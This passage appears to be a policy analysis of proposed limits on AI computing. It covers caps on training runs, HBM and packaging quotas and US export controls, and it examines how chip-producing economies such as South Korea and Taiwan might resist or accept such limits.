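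Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of such a shift:

| Use of an AI company's computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare stronger rules.

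### How much chip demand would survive

A limit on training could reduce demand for chips, because research uses a large share of the computing at leading AI companies. The 64% in Larsen and Dean's example is illustrative, but it is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 went to research and development.

When a company moves chips from research to customers, it can postpone buying new ones. Suppose companies like the one in the example own half of the world's AI chips. If they cut capabilities research from 64% to 19% of their chips, they would free about 22% of all AI chips for other work. If the world had planned to double its stock of AI chips that year, the freed chips would replace less than three months of purchases.

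The freed chips would probably be back in use quickly. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, found that renting an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, cost more than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips are far more efficient. Unless AI companies already have all the customers they want, a limit on research would therefore cause only a dip in chip orders.

The long-term effect of a limit on training depends on why customers want AI. If they have only begun to adopt existing models, demand for chips could grow for years without better models. If most new customers come because of new models, a long limit would eventually flatten chip sales. Nobody has been able to tell which is true, because models have improved throughout the boom.

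A limit that preserved chip demand would spare general computing a loss of investment, but AI companies would still crowd out other chip buyers. They would keep buying HBM, server DRAM and N3 wafers, so competition for supply would ease little for phone and PC makers.

### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the US and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that nobody knows how to make such AI safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

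The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

At half its peak 8-bit speed, one of Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin sites would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 48 minutes. The ban would therefore end the kind of training that leading AI companies do. Sixteen H100s, also at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach that total, so small clusters outside monitored facilities could not break the ban quickly.

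Existing AI models could keep running, and factories could keep making AI chips while inspectors tracked each one. The coalition would try to determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Allowing existing models to run would preserve some demand for new chips, though investors might doubt that customers would pay for more and more computing once models stopped improving. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the agreement's drawbacks.

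Phones and PCs would fall far below the 16-H100 limit, but some scientific computing would exceed it. A university department with 20 H100s for climate simulations would have to accept monitoring, even if it never trained a language model.

The agreement also restricts AI research, partly to keep ordinary computers out of the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s have about 800 times the 8-bit speed of a PC that just meets Microsoft's Copilot+ standard. At that rate, one such PC could do the arithmetic for work that needs 16 H100s today after about six years, although its slow memory would still hold it back. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers or give up on the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

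### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If a limit covers only how chips are used, factories keep making chips that companies could later use for training. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year. After a two-year ban on large training runs, companies would have four times as much capacity as when the ban began. If researchers had also kept cutting the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, companies could train as if they had 36 times the original capacity.

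Progress could therefore jump when the ban ended or if a government abandoned it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and write that if governments removed the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to leave the chips in place as a compromise between safety, cost and political support, and rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a sudden return to training.

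A limit on production would slow the stockpile's growth but not stop it. In the same example, holding chip output at the previous year's level would let capacity double over two years instead of quadrupling. The policies that best protect chip investment therefore leave the most computing power available if a pause fails.

### Limits on sale and ownership

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, a deal in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell AI chips. The aim is to let the US and China each verify where the other's chips are. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes common requirements for AI hardware makers and an international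 agency that would receive reports on computing use directly from the hardware.

Registration alone should have little effect on investment. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise AI chip prices by "a few percent", while the cost of a given amount of computing on AI chips falls about 30% a year. That guess is about AI buyers' costs, and there appears to be no published estimate of what any of the limits in this section would cost buyers of phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

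Plan A does include one possible limit on consumer hardware. It estimates that training a leading model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could arrange secretly. If output of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might cap it and let companies trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, output would double by the mid-2030s.

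A cap on how many accelerators each company could own would affect chip revenue much more than registration would, though TSMC would lose little if the cap applied only to five large companies and smaller ones bought the chips instead. A cap on every company would amount to a limit on production.

US export controls show how a limit on sales to some countries can leave total demand intact. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, after the US required a license to sell its H20 accelerator to China. Its revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier, because buyers elsewhere wanted more accelerators than it could supply. Under a worldwide limit, chipmakers would not have other buyers to turn to.

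Those controls have also affected gamers. In October 2023 the US restricted chip exports to China based largely on the chips' arithmetic speed, and the rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Nvidia then designed a slower version for Chinese gamers. A rule limited to chips with HBM would not have covered the card.

### HBM and CoWoS as control points

HBM and CoWoS look like good places to limit AI computing because accelerators use about nine-tenths of the supply of each, and few companies produce either. A quota on their production would require inspectors at a few dozen factories, whereas a limit on how chips are used would require inspectors to understand what thousands of companies do with them.

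A cap on HBM or advanced packaging would also free scarce resources. For each gigabyte of HBM they stopped making, memory makers could produce three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Accelerator designers without enough HBM or packaging would eventually order fewer N3 wafers, leaving more for phone and PC chip designers. Spare CoWoS packaging capacity would be much less useful to those designers.

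Something like a packaging cap has already occurred by accident. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025. AI chip designers could not get as many accelerators as they wanted, but phone and PC makers faced nothing like the memory shortage that began later in 2025. AI buyers were spending far less then, so the episode is weak evidence of what a cap would do today.

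Accelerator designers have several ways around a CoWoS cap. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor can do similar work, and Nvidia used Amkor for some H200 accelerators meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. They also report that Amazon and Google have adopted Intel's EMIB for some of their AI chips. A packaging quota would have to cover every method that places a processor close to fast memory, including some that Intel uses in ordinary server processors.

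HBM is harder to replace. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reads its 32 gigabytes of GDDR7 at about 1.8 terabytes per second, so matching one Rubin accelerator's bandwidth would take the memory from 12 of these cards. But some AI work needs less bandwidth. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long inputs, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 and no HBM. Cerebras and Groq have built AI chips that keep a model's weights in fast memory on the processor instead of in HBM.

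An HBM cap could hurt gamers and phone makers by pushing AI designers to compete for GDDR7 and LPDDR, the memory used in gaming graphics cards and phones. Both types need much less wafer area per gigabyte than HBM, so total memory output could still rise, but GDDR7 prices could go up before manufacturers adjusted.

Other users need HBM. Broadcom sells networking chips that use it to hold data when the network is congested, and many supercomputers depend on it. These uses are small enough to exempt. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that ranked as the world's fastest in November 2025, has about 44,000 processors with 128 gigabytes of HBM each. That comes to 5.6 million gigabytes, or about 0.13% of the 4.3 billion gigabytes implied by Chiam and colleagues' estimate of HBM demand in 2026.

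A cap on HBM poses a more serious, indirect problem for general computing by reducing the revenue that supports shared factories. AI buyers take almost all HBM, and phones contain none, but AI buyers also use N3 wafers, as phone and PC makers do. As AI takes more of those wafers, the cap removes more of that revenue.

### US controls on HBM exports to China

The US has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, so HBM is one of the few AI parts with a tested legal definition. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on December 2, and exporters had to comply with its HBM provisions by December 31. The bureau said advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's memory capacity and bandwidth. It cited military uses, cyberattacks, weapons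 of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

The rule covers stacks whose "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by area) is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The figures below are approximate.

| Memory | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Area (square millimeters) | Bandwidth density |
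|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip | 5.6 | 100 | 0.06 |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 120 | 6.8 |

GDDR7 would need more than twice its current bandwidth in the same package to exceed the threshold, so the definition clearly separates HBM from the memory in PCs and gaming graphics cards. The definition also doesn't depend on the packaging method, so HBM that used an ordinary substrate instead of an interposer would still count.

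The US also controls HBM made abroad with certain American technology. This matters because SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024) describes a license exception for some HBM exports. Finished accelerators fall under separate limits on processor performance.

A rule from January 2025 uses HBM as a marker of AI chips. It requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor is subject to the controls unless they show otherwise. One way is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) notes that packages without HBM get a higher limit, starting at 35 billion. Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion transistors, so counting transistors alone would wrongly flag it. The rule avoids this by also accepting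 a statement from an approved designer that the chip's performance is below the controlled level.

The rule's effects on China are hard to establish. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM, which delayed the rule's impact. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that HBM had become the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop a substitute, and that same month Huawei announced accelerators with HBM of its own design.

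The bureau said it had designed its chip controls since 2022 to avoid significant harm to global commercial supply chains. Nothing suggests that the HBM rule made phones or PCs more expensive, but the rule did not cap world output, so it does not show how such a cap would affect prices. Because HBM makers could sell to accelerator designers elsewhere, they had no need to return wafers to ordinary DRAM.

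The December 2024 rule also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The new definition relies on features, such as memory cell size, that the newest ordinary DRAM shares. Controls on equipment can therefore also hold back Chinese makers of PC memory, whereas controls on HBM stacks leave them free to expand.

### Holding HBM output flat for two years

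The governments of all HBM-producing countries, including China, could agree to hold HBM output at its 2026 level of 4.3 billion gigabytes a year through 2028. That would be enough each year for about 15 million Rubin accelerators with 288 gigabytes each.

The example assumes that HBM output would otherwise grow 30% a year, that HBM uses a quarter of DRAM wafers in 2026, and that its wafer area per gigabyte stays the same. Memory makers had planned to increase total DRAM wafers by 8% a year. The table shows wafers in 2028, with the 2026 total set at 100.

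| | HBM wafers | Ordinary DRAM wafers | Ordinary DRAM compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 42 | 74 | |
| Cap, and makers expand as planned | 25 | 92 | +23% |
| Cap, and makers expand half as much | 25 | 83 | +12% |
| Cap, and makers stop expanding | 25 | 75 | +1% |

Almost all the benefit to other buyers depends on how memory makers respond. If they canceled their expansion, phone and PC makers would get about as much DRAM as they would without the cap.

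Memory makers already have fabs under construction and long-term agreements to fill, and a cap with a fixed end date would give them a reason to keep buildings ready. But a small surplus can push DRAM prices down sharply, and manufacturers could easily leave cleanrooms partly empty. The middle case therefore seems most plausible. AI companies would take some of the extra DRAM for their servers, so phone and PC makers would gain less than 12%.

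HBM makers might not lose revenue, because buyers would bid up the price of the limited supply. At $3 a gigabit, the low end of TrendForce's forecast for 2027, they would earn about $104 billion a year under the cap. Without it, they would earn about $175 billion in 2028 at the same price. A price of about $5.10 under the cap would make up the difference, and the high end of TrendForce's forecast is $5.50. Governments could collect some of the revenue from higher prices by auctioning the right to make HBM.

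If each accelerator needed the same amount of memory, the cap on gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reduce the number that could be built in 2028 by 41%. Designers would probably use less memory per chip, however. Switching from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks would let them build 22.5 million accelerators a year, only 11% fewer than without the cap. A shorter stack has just as many connections and can be just as fast, so a limit on the total bandwidth of HBM shipped would be harder to avoid than a limit on gigabytes.

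At TSMC, a strict cap would resemble two years of flat AI demand. It would leave more N3 wafers for phone and PC chips and probably would not delay A14. The effect on later nodes would be larger if the cap became permanent or customers expected governments to renew it.

### Limits on factories and tools

Governments could instead stop chipmakers from building advanced fabs or buying the newest lithography machines. Some supporters of a long halt would go further and dismantle existing machines, since inspectors can find a chip factory more easily than a secret research project. This would keep the stockpile of AI chips from growing and would take many years to reverse.

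But these factories also make chips for phones, PCs and servers, which still need a large part of the most advanced wafers even though AI's share is growing. A general shutdown would cut off that supply too.

A partial limit could be proportionally even worse for those users. Suppose AI companies take 60 of every 100 N3 wafers and a limit cuts output to 80. If AI companies outbid everyone else and keep their 60, the supply for general computing falls by half, from 40 wafers to 20. TSMC's reluctance to auction wafers might reduce this loss, but to prevent it, a government would have to reserve wafers for other uses. It would then need to decide which chips count as AI chips, the same problem it would face if it limited the chips directly.

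## Chip-producing economies as a constituency against limits on AI computing

South Korea and Taiwan would have strong reasons to resist a limit that cut spending on AI chips. Chips now make up half of South Korea's exports, and both governments collect record taxes from the chip boom. However, the documented lobbying from 2025 and 2026 was about who could buy chips and chipmaking tools. Neither government appears to have taken a public position on a worldwide cap on AI computing.

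### How much South Korea and Taiwan depend on chips

| Measure | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' share of exports | 52% (November 2026) | 32% (October 2026) |
| Share of exports including computers and other electronics | 61% | 83% |
| Forecast economic growth in 2026 | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Corporate income tax in 2026 | 136 trillion won ($101 billion), forecast | Over NT$1.2 trillion ($38 billion), budgeted |
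| Largest chipmakers' share of stock market value | About 46% (Samsung and SK Hynix, November 2026) | Over 40% (TSMC, late 2025) |
| Those companies' share of national employment | About 0.4% | Under 1% |

South Korea's chip exports reached $63.0 billion in November, 265% more than a year earlier, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). Chips accounted for about 75% of the growth in total exports. Other exports rose 35% overall, although car exports fell slightly.

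Trade statistics don't show how many of these chips went to AI. The South Korean total includes memory for phones and PCs but leaves out data-center storage drives, which the trade ministry counts as computers. Demand for those drives helped raise computer exports by 410% to $7.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). AI has also raised the price of phone memory, so if AI buyers cut back, South Korea would earn less from chips sold to other customers too.

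Taiwan's largest export category is computing, communications and audiovisual products, which includes AI servers. It brought in $47.6 billion in October, compared with $31.2 billion for integrated circuits, according to *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). These figures overstate what Taiwan earns, because the servers contain imported parts such as high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

Economic growth figures avoid that problem by subtracting imports. Taiwan's economy grew 14.36% in the year to the third quarter, with 4.94 percentage points coming from net exports and 6.32 from investment, according to 卡優新聞網's *前3季經濟成長14.22％ 近半世紀來最佳紀錄* (2026). The statistics agency called AI demand the largest contributor but gave no separate figure for it. Part of the investment was chipmakers' equipment purchases, so weaker AI demand would reduce growth through both exports and investment. In November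 the agency raised its full-year forecast from 11.05% to 13.28% (News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026)).

In South Korea, higher chip prices have made the industry a much larger part of the economy. IT manufacturing rose from 9% of output in 2025 to over 20% in 2026, a Bank of Korea official said in 홍's *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑* (2026). Because the bank weights each industry's growth by its share of the economy, 10% growth in IT manufacturing adds 0.9 percentage points to national growth at a 9% share and 2 points at a 20% share. A 10% fall would subtract the same amounts, so national growth will swing more with the chip industry than before (이, 2026, *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*).

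Few people work for the companies that earn this money. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix employed about 110,000 people in South Korea in mid-2025, out of roughly 29 million workers. In the third quarter of 2026, the country's manufacturing output grew 2% from the previous quarter, but services grew only 0.2% (Lee, 2026, *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast*). If jobs were the only link between chipmakers and voters, the industry would have a small constituency.

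### Budgets, savings and pensions

Taxes spread the gains much further. South Korea's finance ministry expects to collect 478.6 trillion won in 2026, about 105 trillion more than in 2025 (Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026)). Corporate tax accounts for about half of the increase. Income tax revenue is rising too, partly because of chipmakers' bonuses and a special dividend from Samsung. Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026) reports that the government can now spend more while borrowing less.

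Korea has yet to collect most of the tax on 2026 profits. Samsung and SK Hynix made 244.9 trillion won in operating profit in the first half of the year but paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax (The Korea Times, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*; Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). The ministry expects corporate tax to reach 216.7 trillion won in 2027, which would exceed income tax revenue (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*).

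Taiwan had collected NT$780.3 billion in corporate income tax by the end of June, almost two-thirds of the amount budgeted for the year (CNA, *財部：今年營所稅估逾1.2兆元 可望再創新高*, 2026). Its government also taxes share trading, and that tax drove a 28.9% rise in tax revenue in August (Hsu, *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market*, 2026).

Taiwan's government also invests directly, owning about 6.4% of TSMC through its National Development Fund. That stake would entitle it to around $1.3 billion of the company's yearly dividend of about $20 billion. South Korea's state pension fund owned more than 7% of both Samsung and SK Hynix in 2025, so a fall in their share prices affects the retirement savings of people who have never bought shares.

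Samsung also had about five million small shareholders in mid-2025, roughly one for every ten people in South Korea. Its shares fell 6.35% on November 6, 2026, as investors worried about US limits on data centers, according to *Black Friday* (Park, 2026). Someone with 5 million won in Samsung shares lost about 318,000 won ($235) that day, which could easily exceed what they would save on a phone if memory became cheaper.

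This exposure can also turn people against relying on chips. By late November the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had fallen about 47% from its June peak, compared with 18% for the Nasdaq. Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for nearly 70% of the lost value, according to industry estimates in Choi's *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (2026).

### The Netherlands, Japan and the United States

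The Dutch chip industry depends mainly on one company, ASML, which is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and had sales of about €33 billion in 2025. ASML has already influenced Dutch policy. In 2024, after it complained about plans to restrict immigration and hinted that it might expand abroad, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around its headquarters. A limit on AI chips would reduce ASML's sales, because its customers would expand less.

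Japan's chip interests are more varied. Its companies make chip testers, coating machines, silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in EUV lithography. The government has also committed trillions of yen to new chip factories, including those of Rapidus, a start-up that plans to make 2-nanometer chips. But chipmaking equipment was only about 4% of Japanese exports in 2024, while cars were about 17%. Japan's large makers of game consoles and other electronics also need affordable memory.

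In the US, AI spending benefits chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, the memory maker Micron, and several makers of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia alone made up about 8% of the S&P 500 in late 2025, so most Americans with a retirement fund own some Nvidia stock. But some Americans who live near planned data centers worry about their electricity bills.

TSMC's planned $265 billion investment in Arizona would add a regional constituency. In March 2025, when the plan was for $165 billion, TSMC said its expansion would support 40,000 construction jobs over four years. Builders and local suppliers depend on the fabs being built, whatever chips the fabs make. A limit on how companies use AI chips would threaten those jobs much less than a limit on new factories, but TSMC could still slow the project if AI demand weakened.

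### Why producers can organize more easily than buyers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often have more influence than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Because everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who did nothing to help, each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work to others.

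Suppose a limit on AI makes memory cheaper, saving the buyers of 1.2 billion phones $50 each, or $60 billion in total. If three memory makers lose that $60 billion between them, each loses an average of $20 billion and can justify paying hundreds of lobbyists, while a phone buyer has little reason to spend even an hour on the issue.

The theory predicts who will organize, but not what they will ask for. A chipmaker might oppose one limit but accept another, such as a cap on HBM output, if it raised the chipmaker's prices. Producers may also care more about whether their rivals face the same rule than about how strict it is.

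### What chip companies and governments lobbied for

| Who lobbied | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and US industry groups, early 2025 | An end to a US rule capping exports of AI chips to most countries | The US announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Permission to sell accelerators to China | The US agreed to allow the H20 in summer 2025 and the faster H200 that December, with conditions |
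| Nvidia, late 2025 | Defeat of the GAIN AI Act, which would have put US buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Congress left it out of the annual defense bill |
| Samsung, SK Hynix and the South Korean government, 2025 | Continued freedom to send US chipmaking tools to the companies' factories in China | The US ended their open-ended permission but granted approvals for 2026 |

The closest case to a fight over limits on AI computing is the export rule that President Biden's administration issued in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have limited how much AI computing power companies could export to more than 100 countries. Nvidia publicly called it misguided and said it would weaken US leadership. President Trump's administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

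Nvidia got most of what it wanted, but lobbying may not have been decisive. Large cloud companies also disliked the export rule, and the new administration wanted to sell American AI abroad. Nvidia gained less than it had hoped from permission to sell the H20 to China, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it.

The GAIN AI Act shows that AI companies and chip companies don't always agree. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill, which would have given them first claim on scarce accelerators. Nvidia opposed it because it wanted to choose its own customers.

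Producer governments have also imposed limits. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to a list of companies that its exporters need permission to supply. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools since 2023, under US pressure, although China was one of the toolmakers' largest markets. These governments accepted lost sales to protect their security and their relations with the US, while other customers were buying more.

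In November 2026, fears of US limits on data centers after the midterm elections pushed South Korea's KOSPI down more than 5% on each of two consecutive days. Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il promised measures to calm the market and said the government would monitor the effects of the election and look for new opportunities for cooperation. Park reports no objection from him to US limits. He may have objected in private, but in public he tried to protect South Korean investors from the shock.

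### Who would benefit from a limit

Phone and PC makers are the most obvious allies for a limit that frees memory or wafers. Like memory makers, they are few enough and large enough to organize. After a 1986 agreement between the US and Japan set minimum prices for Japanese DRAM, memory became scarce and expensive, and in 1989 the chief executives of leading US computer companies formed a lobbying group. The two countries dropped the minimum prices when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

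Carmakers have won government help too. During the chip shortage in early 2021, officials from the US, Germany and Japan asked Taiwan to supply more chips to their carmakers, and TSMC said it would give those chips priority where it could. In both cases, the buyers wanted more chips for themselves. Phone and PC makers could likewise ask for reserved memory or more factories without supporting any limit on AI.

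Samsung sells phones as well as memory, so higher memory prices raise its costs in one business and its profits in the other. In 2026 the gain from memory is far larger, so Samsung is unlikely to campaign for cheaper DRAM. Apple, HP and Xiaomi don't have that conflict, but they need good relations with their memory suppliers.

Many South Korean households have yet to benefit much from the boom. Consumer spending fell 0.2% in the third quarter, the first fall in nearly four years, even as the economy grew, according to Lee (2026), *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*. The Bank of Korea raised its interest rate to 3.25% in November, partly because growth had been stronger than expected, so borrowers pay more whether or not they work for a chipmaker. The bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, argued that chipmakers' profits would reach households through taxes, dividends and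 investment.

Some evidence supports Shin's view. In August the bank saw signs that spending was rising in areas that benefit from the chip industry, though the rise did not yet show in national figures (임 and 이, 2026, *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황*). It expected larger bonuses to strengthen the effect in 2027. If that happens, more households will have a reason to defend the industry.

The strongest opposition to AI expansion may come from people who live near data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, is concerned about water, power shortages and electricity bills, and wants to suspend approvals for new data centers until there are safeguards for residents. Chipmakers in South Korea can do little about such limits, because they have no votes and few employees in Texas. But data-center developers can move a project to another state, so a local ban may change where AI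 chips go without reducing how many the world buys.

### Producer governments' worries about relying on chips

South Korean officials also worry about depending so heavily on one industry. After November's record exports, Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said the government would develop sources of growth beyond chips and narrow the gap between large and small companies (The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026)). The expected jump in corporate tax revenue has revived calls for new budget rules and for a Future Fund to save some of the windfall.

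The Bank of Korea has estimated the effects of a scenario in which AI investment is delayed, borrowing becomes harder and Chinese companies produce more memory. By 2028, memory prices would be 51% lower than in the bank's main forecast, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*. Economic growth would be 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027 and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028, leaving output about 1.5% below the forecast.

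The losses to profits, tax revenue and pension funds from so large a fall in prices would be much larger than the 1.5% figure suggests, because these growth figures measure the volume of production. A factory that sells the same number of chips at half the price adds as much to real output but earns far less money.

A government worried about its economy's dependence on chips might accept slower AI growth in return for stability, or it might defend chip revenue to pay for new industries. South Korea is so far trying to diversify while helping chipmakers expand.

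### A few suppliers can block a limit or enforce it

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM. A worldwide cap would fail if South Korea refused to join, but if it agreed, inspectors could cover that supply by visiting two companies. Taiwan has a similar position in advanced processors, and the Netherlands has one in EUV machines. China has no EUV machines from ASML, because the Dutch government has refused to license their export since 2019.

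The suppliers are also easier to pressure because there are so few of them. Taiwan sent 34% of its exports to the US in October, and the US is its most important source of weapons. South Korea sent about 25% of its November exports to China and 22% to the US. If the US and China agreed on a limit, neither Taiwan nor South Korea could easily refuse it. If only the US wanted one, South Korea would have to choose between its two largest customers.

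### How the ozone agreement won over chemical companies

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful comparison because it limited a profitable product made by a few large companies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed strict rules for years, but it supported an international limit in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

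Scientific evidence was one reason DuPont changed its position. The company also expected to sell substitutes, and an international agreement would stop foreign rivals from selling cheap CFCs. The original treaty gave producers time by requiring industrial countries to halve CFC use over about a decade. Governments later tightened this to a full phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and later exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

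Poorer countries received longer deadlines and, from 1991, money from a fund that richer countries financed. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production in stages.

Chip producers would be much harder to compensate. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas South Korea expects Samsung and SK Hynix to earn 638 trillion won in operating profit in 2026. If a limit cut that profit by a quarter, fully compensating the two companies would cost about $118 billion a year, hundreds of times what China and India received in total. Memory makers could partly make up the loss by selling more ordinary DRAM, but its price would fall once it stopped being scarce.

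### Terms that might change producers' position

Governments could reduce opposition without replacing all the lost profit. At a tax rate of 25%, the same loss would cost South Korea's treasury about 40 trillion won a year. Jun reports that the Future Fund could grow to 212.3 trillion won if the government added its extra tax revenue, enough to cover the treasury's loss for about five years. The fund would protect public spending, but not shareholders or chipmakers' bonuses.

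Phasing in a limit would help because governments and companies plan years ahead. South Korea's revenue forecast for 2027 already relies on 80 trillion won more corporate tax than in 2026. A limit that began in 2029 would leave time to adjust budgets and finish fabs already under construction. But AI companies would use the delay to stockpile chips, as Chinese companies did before the US restricted HBM exports.

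Purchase guarantees could protect producers from a glut. Suppose governments promise memory makers at least $10 a gigabyte for 5 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The guarantee would cost $10 billion if the market price fell to $8, and nothing if it stayed above $10. Memory makers would then have less reason to cancel new factories when a limit began, and phone and PC makers would be more likely to get the extra supply. But taxpayers would cover the cost of a price collapse, which may be hard to defend after memory makers have had years of record profits.

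A limit could even appeal to memory makers if it protected them from building too much. They can't legally agree among themselves to restrict output. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing DRAM prices. A government cap would let memory makers limit HBM production without breaking competition law. It would also transfer money to them from AI companies, giving the AI companies a strong reason to fight it.

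South Korean companies would probably insist that China join any such cap. The Bank of Korea found that high prices are already drawing Chinese companies into the memory market, while established producers are also expanding. If the cap covered only South Korean and American factories, Chinese companies could sell the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix were no longer allowed to make.
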